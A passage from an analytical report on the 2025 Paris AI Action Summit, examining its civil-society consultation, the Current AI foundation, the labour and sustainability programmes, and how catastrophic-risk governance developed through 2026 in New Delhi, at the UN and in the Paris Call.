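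| Report card on company commitments | Experts | None in the Paris Statement |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | Experts | None in the Paris Statement |
| Task force on labour disruption | Experts | Network of observatories on jobs |
| Energy-efficiency leaderboard and mandatory standards | Experts | A leaderboard, but no mandatory standards in the Paris Statement |

Requests for research, funding or information fared best, while those that would have constrained companies produced almost nothing. The consultation may have contributed little even to the successes. The Seoul ministers were expecting Bengio's report four months before the consultation opened, and UN members had agreed on the panel by the end of its first week. The energy leaderboard is closer to what the experts had asked for, but that does not show that it was launched because of them.

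On the law, European leaders moved away from what the public had asked for. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that Ursula von der Leyen promised in Paris to cut red tape, and that Macron and the EU's digital chief indicated they would simplify European rules. Soon after the summit, the EU dropped its planned directive on liability for harm from AI. Governments are free to disagree with an online consultation, especially one with such a skewed sample, but they could hardly then cite its 11,000 participants as support for the outcome.

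Civil-society groups still wanted firmer rules after the summit. On 11 February, 61 people at an official side event proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers narrowed the proposals to ten and asked civil-society organisations to rank them, and 44 responded. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on a scale where 10 would mean everyone had put a measure first. Legally binding "red lines" for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems scored 7.25, and compulsory independent audits 6.52. Large "AI for Good" projects scored 3.77, and protections for sustainability, equity and labour 3.57. Regular AI summits came last, with 3.16. Some European officials had similar doubts about the summits and told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to them.

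The survey gives some support to the idea that a wider agenda can broaden support for work on catastrophic risk. When asked to choose, groups with many different concerns put binding rules for dangerous systems ahead of the subjects that France had added. However, the organisers recruited respondents through their own networks, so many were already specialists in AI governance. The red lines were also meant to protect human rights as well as to prevent catastrophe. A broad coalition for stricter rules may well have existed in Paris, but it had no means of getting those rules into the text.

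### What civil-society groups found in Paris

Several participants thought the summit had genuinely opened up. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025), Creative Commons, the non-profit behind widely used copyright licences, reported "a welcome diversity of civil society voices" on panels and in workshops. It was an official participant and spoke on a panel about international governance. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that France had done a good job of "broadening the tent". She said she had never been to a big AI gathering where people could criticise market concentration so sharply, though she heard the freest conversations at fringe events. The digital-rights group Access Now credited the French government with leadership, but thought the Paris Statement contained no tangible action.

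Civil-society groups found it extremely difficult to get a ticket to the summit, according to Konstantinos Komaitis in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025). Five days before the opening, more than 40 experts and campaigners complained in Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025) that nobody yet knew which organisations would be invited or on what terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, examined the programme as leaders were travelling to Paris. It found that industry speakers notably outnumbered those from civil society, and that no panel in the main programme dealt with discrimination or sustainability.

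EFF's complaint is compatible with the ministry's figures. The ministry counted slightly more civil-society representatives than business leaders at the summit, but the programme gave business more of the speaking slots. Some sessions were well mixed. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* describes a panel where Nighat Dad, who runs a Pakistani digital-rights foundation, sat with the president of Microsoft and the head of the OECD. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, the New Zealand academic Ali Knott listed the famous scientists and senior officials under "big cheeses" and the campaigners and think tanks under "smaller cheeses".

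Hardly anyone outside government claims to have influenced the main text. Komaitis writes that only governments contributed to it, and that leaders met behind closed doors on the second day. Even Creative Commons acknowledged that civil society did not "hold the pen" and was not in the room with the leaders. The drafting history fits these accounts. EU governments could comment on the drafts directly, but the safety paragraph did not change after campaigners objected to the leaked version.

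Companies had no formal vote on the statement either, but they had other ways to reach governments. OpenAI executives told Axios about private meetings in which government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. This is the company's own account, and campaigners may have had private meetings too. But a company with billions to spend can offer a president investment that a digital-rights group can't, and inviting 500 civil-society representatives does not remove that advantage.

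Experts who followed the summit with developing countries in mind were divided. Faisal Lalani, one of three contributors to New America's discussion, said the hosts had certainly brought the "Majority World", the countries outside the rich world where most people live, to the table. He also wanted those countries to initiate more commitments and, in the long term, to have proportional representation. Laura Kupe, who helped run an official side event where a minister from Barbados was the main speaker, hoped such collaboration would continue. Nicolás Grossman thought the summit had missed an opportunity to address the deep inequalities that AI is worsening between countries.

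African organisations held some of their liveliest discussions outside the summit. Schoemaker's *Where Are All The People?* describes an African AI Village that Qhala, Smart Africa and other groups convened independently. Speakers there called on Africans to stop asking for permission and build their own models and skills. The Paris summit gave these organisations a reason to gather, which Bletchley, with its short guest list, would hardly have done, but it did not give them control of its agenda.

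In a 2026 update to their earlier proposals, Velasco and colleagues find that participation has grown, but that each host still controls the agenda and there is no permanent secretariat. If one host invites unions because it wants to discuss jobs, the next host can therefore leave them out.

Renaissance Numérique's appeal had asked for three changes that would have given participants more influence: open selection of civil-society groups, money for those that can't afford to take part, and a duty to respond to what they submit. The duty to respond would have been the easiest to adopt. The organisers could still have left out thresholds and a report card, but they would have had to explain why in public.

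## What the public-interest, labour, culture and sustainability programmes delivered

The governments that signed the Paris Statement promised public-interest AI "for all and by all", according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Most of the people this phrase covers were not in Paris and did not help draft the statement. They might still come to value the process if it brought them something useful, such as software in their own language or better pay for labelling data.

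By the summer of 2026, the programmes had produced a working prototype of a translation device, a foundation that had barely begun to spend its money, and a set of voluntary promises about work and the environment. Developing countries had a real part in some of this, but they were nearly always the same few.

### Current AI's money

The Paris Statement announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. Its founders wanted to make existing projects less fragmented and to support work on data, models, audits, computing power and training. Current AI, the foundation launched at the summit, appears to be the body meant to do this. Partnership on AI describes it as a "global foundation and incubator". Four of the platform's five founders from developing countries became partners of Current AI.

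The foundation started with an announced 400 million dollars. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, calls this an "initial endowment", which suggests the foundation already had the money. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, describes it as commitments, which now exceed 400 million dollars. The foundation could draw on an endowment at once but would have to wait for donors to honour their commitments.

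The French government contributed 100 million euros, about a quarter of the total. In July 2026, Stanciuc reported that the foundation had only just started spending. There seems to be no public figure for how much the donors had paid by then.

Current AI wants to raise 2.5 billion dollars over five years, which at a steady pace would mean about 700 million in the first 17 months. Fundraising is seldom steady, and a new foundation has little to show donors in its first year, but donors had promised nearly all of the money pledged so far by the day Current AI launched.

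Much of the delay came from building the organisation. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, took the job in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. In Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, an interview from her first six months in the job, she describes Current AI as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government organisation, and admits that this combination complicates its work.

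That is a reasonable excuse for a slow start. But Bdeir also argues that a handful of companies are deciding how everyone will use AI and that little time is left to change this. If she is right, the year spent setting up the foundation was a serious delay.

### Who runs it and what it pays for

The MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven "core partners" and nine "country partners". The core partners are the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The country partners are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland.

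France is the only government on both lists. The release does not explain who votes on grants, so the lists don't show who makes the decisions. But the core group, which presumably has the most influence, included no institution from a developing country, and none of the eleven entrepreneurs and investors the release names as "champions" worked for an organisation based in one.

The foundation's chair is Martin Tisné, who also leads AI Collaborative and was France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He therefore had close ties to two of the main funders from the start. These ties probably helped raise the money, but they make it more important to have clear rules for choosing grants.

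Google seems out of place among the core partners of a foundation that hopes to offer a public alternative to the big technology companies. Bdeir, quoted by Stanciuc, answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no financial return. But a company can still benefit from what it funds. Google could train its own models on an open dataset, and it might be less keen on a free product that drew users away from its assistant.

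Tisné told Kahn that the main obstacle to public-interest AI is a shortage of data, not of computing power. Governments hold health records and other information that could be useful for research but isn't online, and they could collect data that no private company would pay for. He wanted Current AI to help open up such data while protecting privacy. The foundation would also support open-source software, small models for particular tasks, and audits of AI systems.

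His diagnosis is convincing for languages with few written texts, but a country that has the data still needs computers to train a model and people to maintain it. At the launch, Macron promised partners access to computing power as well as data. He also said Current AI would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", so the foundation had a European industrial purpose as well as a global one.

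Bdeir divides the work into three parts: giving grants to people who build public-interest technology, building some of it with partners, and connecting these projects to one another. The work with partners produced the first visible result.

### The device built with Bhashini

Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, presented a handheld AI device in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), a record of the session, describes the device's first application. A person with impaired vision presses a button and asks about their surroundings in their own language while the device takes a picture. One model transcribes the speech and another translates the text into English. A language model then answers the question using the picture, and the device translates the answer back into the user's language and reads it aloud.

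The device does all of this without an internet connection, so it can work in places with poor coverage and does not have to send private data to a company. To fit the models onto it, engineers stored their numbers with less precision, a technique called quantisation that usually loses some accuracy. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said accuracy had not fallen in this case. On stage, the device correctly named the three brands of chocolate bar on a table. But the demonstration consisted of a few questions in Hindi and English, so it could not test his claim or show how well the device handles the 20 or so other languages it supports.

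The prototype took five or six weeks to build, so Current AI could move fast once it had staff and a capable partner. Bhashini supplied most of the language technology. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said the programme had begun in 2023 with one employee and almost no digital text for many languages, so it sent translators out to create some. By the time of the session, Bhashini had about 250 models and, according to Digital Watch, handled 15 million requests a day.

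India was a partner in this project, not just a recipient of aid. Bhashini provided the models and committed 110,000 dollars to a competition for developers who want to build on the device. Current AI contributed the hardware, a lead engineer and a way to release the result for anyone to use. The Paris summit deserves only part of the credit, because Bhashini's models would have existed without Current AI.

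The device also shows what Indian officials meant by sovereignty. It runs on a small computer from Nvidia, an American company, though the lead engineer, Andrew Tergis, said the software does not depend on it. In the same session, Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who co-chaired the governance group before the Paris summit, argued that no country controls every layer of AI, from energy and chips to applications. For him, sovereignty in practice means a choice of suppliers. A free design that works with several kinds of chip adds a little to that choice.

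Stanciuc illustrates the foundation's aim with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants help in a language that most AI systems handle badly. The device is clearly meant for someone like her, but in February 2026 it was still a prototype, and its makers were asking developers to find uses for it.

### Language, culture and the people who own it

None of the three actions in the Paris Statement was about culture, and the text gave artists and writers no new right to keep their work out of AI training or to be paid for its use.

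Current AI has done more for language and culture. Besides the work with Bhashini, it set up a grant programme called Culture Preservation. Bdeir traces the programme to a time she used an image generator to try to make an invitation for an iftar, the meal that breaks the daily Ramadan fast. The generator produced orange hummus, tiny portions and a table without water. She concluded that the generator's picture of the Arab world came largely from Western images, many of them colonial.

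Abhishek Singh told a similar story about women from a tribal community in the Indian state of Jharkhand who were labelling pictures for AI training. One of them knew that an insect others would have marked as a pest was good for the plants. Her correction made the data more accurate as well as more representative. A farmer who relied on a model trained on the wrong label might have killed a useful insect.

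The Bhashini device does not solve this problem by itself, because its language model answers in English and a separate model then translates the answer. Someone who asks a question in Bengali can therefore get a fluent Bengali answer that still reflects English-language sources. Translation gives people access to AI, but the insect would still be mislabelled unless someone like the woman in Jharkhand helped create the training data.

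Collecting such data can bring creators' rights into conflict with open data. Both were popular causes in Paris, and the French agenda never resolved the conflict. Tisné pointed out that some indigenous communities regard data about their culture as part of their heritage and want to control it. Bouverot said that individual rights have to be balanced against the need to represent whole cultures. An open dataset of songs or folk remedies may help a small language survive, but it also lets any company use them for free.

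One solution would be to let communities set licence conditions, for example free use for schools and paid use for companies. This would be less open than many open-source developers would like, and somebody would have to enforce the conditions. Current AI could test such licences in its grants, which would help creators more than another declaration.

### The employers' pledge

The labour programme relied on employers. More than 70 signed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work at the summit, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). They promised to consult and bargain with unions, train their staff, and raise labour standards in the AI supply chain. UNI, the union federation, called the pledge one of the summit's significant outcomes. Its approval carries some weight because unions often complain about vague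 corporate promises, but UNI gave it only three days after the summit.

The most unusual commitment concerns data workers, who label pictures, rate chatbots' answers and filter violent material out of training data. Much of this work takes place in developing countries. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), employers commit to requiring their AI suppliers to respect global standards for these workers, including living wages, safe and healthy workplaces, and fundamental labour rights. Partnership on AI welcomed the clause, though it was not a neutral judge because its own guidelines had informed the pledge. Those guidelines also give employers practical help in carrying out the clause.

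The clause has to work through a chain of contracts. Suppose a French insurer signs the pledge and buys a chatbot from an American developer, which pays a contractor in Nairobi to label its data. The insurer has to ask the developer for better conditions, and the developer has to ask the contractor. The contractor's workers earn more only if both requests succeed and somebody checks. An insurer that accounts for a tiny share of the developer's sales has little leverage, but 70 employers making the same demand might achieve more, especially if governments added it to their own purchasing rules.

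Data workers also have a less direct say than the employers. UNI Global Union represents more than 20 million workers in 150 countries, according to its *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), so some workers from developing countries had a voice through their unions. The pledge mentions workers without a union only as people for others to protect.

Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, told the summit that governments faced a choice between growing inequality and giving workers a real say over AI. According to Euronews (2025), she warned that inequality could reach an immoral level if the workers affected have no part in the talks. She argues that AI raises the income of those who own it, and that workers get a share only if they can bargain for one.

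Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly agreed. The day before she spoke, he wrote on his blog that AI could easily upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and that early intervention might be necessary. Partnership on AI noted that JD Vance had also said workers should have a central role in deciding how AI is used, although he meant American workers. The summit's organisers might therefore have found common ground with Washington on labour, at least if they had left out the supply chain abroad.

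The employers signed during the week of the summit, so their signatures don't show what they did afterwards. A useful follow-up would count how many put the clause into contracts with AI suppliers and compare data workers' pay before and after.

### Watching the labour market

The network of observatories on AI and jobs was meant to supply better figures. It began in the summit's working group on the future of work, which brought together almost 40 representatives of governments, unions, employers, businesses and universities. The group wanted the network to connect international, national and private bodies that already study AI's effects on employment. The network would also look at algorithmic management, in which software assigns shifts, sets targets or rates workers.

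Sharing methods could help a great deal, because estimates of how many jobs AI will replace differ enormously. If two countries count in the same way, a government can tell whether its workers are unusually exposed. The experts who wanted a task force on labour disruption had hoped for something closer to action, but a government needs to know which jobs are disappearing before it can design a good retraining programme.

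Relying on a network of existing bodies puts poorer countries at a disadvantage. The network would have the most information about countries that already have such bodies, while in many developing countries a large share of people work informally, for employers who keep no records. A data worker paid by the task may not appear in any official survey. The network would need to pay for new surveys in those countries to include them on equal terms, but the Paris Statement only welcomed the idea of a network and promised no money for this.

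### The coalition for sustainable AI

France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, led the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 founders, including 37 technology companies. Ten governments supported the coalition, including Britain's, which had refused to sign the Paris Statement.

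The founding companies included the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the Chinese search company Baidu, and France's Mistral AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which run or rent many of the world's largest data centres, were not among them. The coalition therefore began without several of the companies whose electricity use matters most. All eleven founding research institutions were in Europe or Canada.

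The coalition's main task was to agree on how to measure AI's environmental impact, which is difficult because the result depends on what a company counts. For example, a hypothetical company's chips use 300 kilowatt-hours to answer a million questions, or 0.3 watt-hours each. Cooling and idle servers use another 200 kilowatt-hours, which raises the figure to 0.5 watt-hours. If training the model took 10 gigawatt-hours and it answers 10 billion questions before the company retires it, training adds 1 watt-hour per question. The company could honestly report either 0.3 or 1.5 watt-hours per question.

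By the time of the summit, more than 30 public and private partners had written a roadmap for standards. It sets out guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact and suggests how three big standards organisations, the ITU, ISO and the IEEE, could work together. Agnès Pannier-Runacher, the French minister for ecological transition, presented it as a concrete result. The roadmap was an achievement, but it is a plan for agreeing on standards, so companies can't yet use it to report their figures.

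France already had something closer to a finished standard, a voluntary framework for "frugal AI" (AI that uses as few resources as possible), published in June 2024, eight months before the summit. More than 100 companies, associations, researchers and public bodies had helped write it. The summit gave France a chance to promote this approach abroad. An ITU working group also planned to measure the footprint of different AI tasks and report before the UN climate conference of November 2025.

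The International Energy Agency (IEA) took on the most ambitious measurement work, an observatory intended to gather data on how much energy data centres and AI models need and to track how AI could cut emissions elsewhere. When it opened the observatory in April 2025, the agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Governments can use such figures to plan power stations and grids even if they have no interest in the summits.

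Better measurement and more efficient models may not reduce total energy use. If each answer needs half as much electricity but people ask three times as many questions, consumption rises by half. The coalition's launch document sets no limit on total use, and the French government was seeking investment in new data centres at the same summit. A climate campaigner could fairly call the programme a way to make growth cleaner, which is worthwhile but less than the word "sustainable" suggests.

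India joined this work later. In a New Delhi speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), Bouverot said that France and India had co-chaired a working group on resilience. She said they were also launching a Resilient AI Challenge with other partners to find ways to make AI more sustainable. The contest resembled the Frugal AI Challenge, held in preparation for the Paris summit, in which more than 60 teams designed energy-efficient models for tasks such as detecting illegal deforestation. Such contests produce useful ideas, but the ideas save electricity only if companies adopt them.

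### Five countries out of more than 130

Largely the same developing countries had formal roles in both the public-interest and sustainability programmes. The table shows the five that founded the public-interest platform announced in the Paris Statement.

| Country | Signed at Bletchley | Country partner of Current AI at launch | Supported the sustainability coalition at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
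| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Morocco | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |

India gained the most influence, although it was on neither launch list. It had strong technology of its own, it hosted the following summit, and France wanted it as an ally. Morocco also became more involved, and Current AI announced a closer partnership with the Moroccan government in July 2025. The other twelve members of the Group of 77 and China that signed the Paris Statement are in none of the three groups of founding governments, although two Chinese companies and a Thai public research centre joined the sustainability coalition.

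A foundation with no chief executive could hardly have worked with 50 governments, so having few active partners is not in itself a failure. But a country's influence depended a good deal on what it already had. Bhashini had models, engineers and prize money to offer, while countries such as Cambodia or Djibouti, which "by all" was also meant to include, would have had much less to bring.

Current AI could become more inclusive by reserving several rotating seats on its grant committee for countries that contribute no money. Donors might object to losing control over their money, but the UN's climate funds already give developing countries a large share of their board seats, so the idea is plausible.

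### From delivery to legitimacy

Output legitimacy, in Scharpf's sense, requires results. Prototypes, pledges and plans for standards can raise hopes but have not yet solved anyone's problem. The energy observatory comes closer to a result, since governments can already use its figures. On this evidence, the programmes had given the Paris summit only a little output legitimacy by the summer of 2026. That might change quickly if Current AI spends its money well.

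Credit for successful delivery might also go to someone other than the organisers. A farmer who gets good advice in her own language may thank the Indian government, or whoever sold her the device, without having heard of the Paris summit. Her government would know where some of the help came from, and governments decide whether to comply with international agreements. The test for the summit series is therefore whether officials in New Delhi, Nairobi or Rabat become more willing to accept a decision they dislike because earlier decisions helped them.

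None of these programmes was designed to reduce catastrophic risk. If they all succeeded, blind users would have a helpful device, data workers would earn a living wage, and companies would report their energy use honestly, but a frontier developer could still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Their failure would not show that governments are unable to cooperate on dangerous models.

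Current AI's grants for audits have the most obvious connection to safety. Auditors who learn to examine a model for bias gain some skills that also help in testing it for dangerous abilities. But the tests are very different, and the small models that Tisné favours are not the ones that cause most concern. The foundation's commitment to openness could help or harm safety, a question on which Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed in Paris.

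Bdeir's argument for openness resembles the best case for the wider agenda. She doubts that openness can win support for its safety value alone, so she appeals to governments' wish to depend less on American companies and expects the safety benefits to follow. By safety she means that outsiders can find and correct harmful mistakes, for example in systems used by the police or in war. The same tactic might work for catastrophic risk, but only if somebody added safety conditions to what governments want.

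It would also be hard to prove that the programmes won new supporters for stricter safety rules, since four of the five countries (all but Morocco) had signed the Bletchley Declaration more than a year before the programmes began.

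## What happened to catastrophic-risk governance after Paris

The claim that a wider agenda would give work on catastrophic risk a broader and longer-lasting base is a forecast, and by December 2026 it could be checked against almost 22 months of events. "Durable" is vague, so the check needs signs that both sides could accept: governments are still doing the work, more states back it, it has survived elections that brought in sceptical leaders, and it has gained obligations or money. The work must also be about catastrophic risk. A summit series that continues to meet about farming and hospitals may be worthwhile, but its survival does not confirm the claim.

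Work on catastrophic risk continued after the Paris summit and expanded quickly in the autumn of 2026, but it is much harder to show that the summit helped.

### What carried on from the earlier summits

Bengio's team published a second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit, although the United States withheld its support. The network of safety institutes that governments founded in November 2024 also survived, but it dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits had, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

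Legislators imposed the strictest new duties on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable ones. California enacted its own law on frontier developers the following month. Both laws require more than any summit text, and neither resulted from the Paris agenda.

### More signatures in New Delhi

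India hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. The news agency AFP reported that 86 states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 28 more than had signed in Paris. The Indian government gave a figure of 88, which included international organisations. China signed again, and the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris Statement, signed this time.

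This looks like a success for the broad approach. The governments that host most of the leading developers had rejected one inclusive text, but they accepted another at the first summit in the series held in a developing country. India had not narrowed the agenda to get their agreement.

But the declaration committed its signatories to little. They called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and relied on voluntary measures led by industry, but did not undertake to test any model or set a threshold for severe risk. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Washington evidently saw no conflict between that position and its signature. Its return therefore shows that a broad forum can keep a reluctant great power involved, which Falkner thought important, but only by requiring very little of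 that power.

In New Delhi, several frontier developers also made voluntary promises to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to improve their tests in more languages and settings. These promises were much weaker than the Seoul commitments. The promise on languages matters for safety because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. A brief from the UN's scientific panel later made this point about languages from Africa to the Caribbean, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). Testing in more languages therefore serves both inclusion and safety, though it mostly addresses everyday harms.

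One of the summit's seven working groups, on "safe and trusted AI", dealt with safety, but the money went to other goals. Microsoft, for example, said it was on track to invest 50 billion dollars by the end of the decade to bring AI to lower-income countries, far more than the summits have raised for testing dangerous models.

At India's summit, civil-society groups had much the same complaint as in Paris. Company heads met government leaders at their own round table, and a critic on the website Tech Policy Press objected that unions and human rights defenders had no equivalent. Another article on the site argued that India, like France, had treated its summit mainly as a trade event.

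A year after Paris, Bouverot restated the French case in New Delhi and described joint projects with India. These projects are good evidence that the sustainability part of the wider agenda continued after the summit, but they don't bear on catastrophic risk.

### A UN process that survived an American vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus on detailed rules for the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the Paris signatories had backed. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments meet once a year for the dialogue.

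In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The UN went ahead despite an explicit objection from the country with the most advanced AI industry, a test the summits have never passed. The United States refused to sign in Paris, and the hosts in New Delhi avoided another refusal by keeping the text undemanding.

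The Group of 77's main concern in the UN talks was development. Its members wanted help with skills and computing power, and a panel with experts from every region. They got a regionally balanced panel, and the dialogue's agenda covered the divide between rich and poor countries as well as risk. France had offered a similar mix in Paris, but at the UN each of these countries has a vote.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) describes the dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. In a preliminary report presented on the opening day, the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI systems could do. The best argument for a broad forum depends on officials learning in this way, and here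 the evidence came from experts their own governments had helped to choose.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He must have meant meetings devoted to AI governance, since every UN member had a part in the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. The number is still encouraging for supporters of inclusion, but it is awkward for the Paris summit's organisers. More than 80 governments attended in Paris and more than 100 sent delegations to New Delhi, yet by his count it was the UN that reached most of the developing world.

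Some people worked on safety in both Paris and Geneva. Rebecca Finlay, who had predicted in Paris that participants would go on discussing safety, helped lead the Geneva discussion on safe and secure AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argues that the risks have arrived and that governments already have a roadmap for dealing with them. Her role in Geneva is weak evidence that the Paris summit led to later safety work, since her organization, Partnership on AI, had worked on safety for years, but it is the kind of continuity that defenders of the wider agenda hoped for.

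The UN process is weaker on obligations. The panel can describe a danger and participants in the dialogue can discuss it, but neither group can require a company to delay a model.

### The countries Bletchley left out

States made their firmest joint demands of the period in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The signatories want mandatory tests before deployment, with companies giving independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

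Leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Their earlier signatures are a rough test of whether Paris broadened support.

| Earlier summit texts | States in the group | Signed the September call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Paris | 22 | 9 (41%): Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
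| Bletchley, not Paris | 6 | 1 (17%): Türkiye |
| Paris, not Bletchley | 36 | 7 (19%): Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Norway, South Africa |
| Neither | about 130 | 3 (2%): Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova |

This table is encouraging for defenders of the Paris summit. Britain did not invite Finland or Norway to Bletchley, and both first signed a text from the summit series in their own name in Paris. Less than two years later, they led the most ambitious attempt by states to control frontier AI. The states added in Paris were about eight times as likely to sign as those with no record in the series.

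However, governments with a strong interest in AI may simply go to more meetings and sign more texts, which would explain the pattern even if Paris did not create their interest. Finland and Norway are also rich European democracies that would presumably have accepted an invitation to a summit about catastrophic risk alone. Their example is therefore much stronger evidence for inviting more countries than for adding subjects such as work and culture.

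The call drew less support from developing countries. Five members of the Group of 77 signed, and three of them (Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had already been at Bletchley. Bahrain, the fourth, had signed neither text. The fifth, South Africa, was the only one of the Paris summit's seven Group of 77 newcomers to join at the launch. It had a separate reason to care about the subject, having put AI on the G20's agenda when it chaired that group in 2025. The call remained open to others after the launch.

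The call does address exclusion, a concern that critics of Bletchley had pressed, while keeping its hard demands about control. The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and they want trusted evaluation for countries in every region.

The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Le Monde Informatique mentioned that France had not signed in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

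### France returns to safety

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron held his own meeting on frontier AI. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four research or civil-society groups.

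On the subjects it covers, the new text is far more specific than the Paris Statement. It addresses loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Dutch government's version commits developers to disclosing known risks and to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format so that others can compare them.

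Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so someone must still decide what is appropriate. On incidents, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". There is also a small discrepancy between the texts, as the Élysée version lists verification among the areas that need immediate results and the Canadian version does not.

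Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the declaration too weak, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. In Seoul in 2024, Google and Meta had both promised to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Only five of the ten companies on the new list had made that promise (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), and most of the others do not build frontier models. The Paris Call involves states much more closely than the Seoul commitments did, but it has lost important companies and has no equivalent of that promise.

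Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined the list of states by 10 November, bringing it to nine, and two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state or government. Two of the nine belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, which is rich, and Sierra Leone, which is one of the poorest countries in the world. Neither had signed the Paris Statement in February 2025, so their support for the new text cannot be explained by their having signed the earlier one.

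Two declarations from the same week allow a rough test of the trade-off between breadth and depth. On 10 November, at the Paris Peace Forum, France presented a separate declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI. Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), including the United Arab Emirates, which was not yet listed as a signatory of the frontier text. The declaration on children attracted several times as many governments as the one on dangerous models, although the host, city and week were the same. The comparison is imperfect, since France may have started seeking signatures for one text earlier than the other. It still suggests that governments that support a declaration on a popular subject will not automatically support one on an unpopular subject.

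France cited advances in AI to explain its return to safety. In Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), the president warns of "real risks" to security and asks for independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers. The post announcing the meeting, which Stanciuc reproduces, opens with the statement that AI is advancing very fast. Macron did not present the meeting as a result of the 2025 summit. In fairness to Bouverot, France changed its agenda when the evidence became harder to dispute, as her rule of following the scientific consensus required.

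In a video message on 23 November, Macron also argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, an approach consistent with the theory of clubs. This would be issue linkage with a reward that even American companies want. France cannot offer it alone, because the EU sets the rules for its single market, and only three EU members were among the first nine signatories. But this was the first time someone with influence over a large market had proposed a penalty for staying outside.

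### Guterres and Mottley in Bridgetown

Macron sent his message to a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown. The summit drew more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The summit issued a call for action asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

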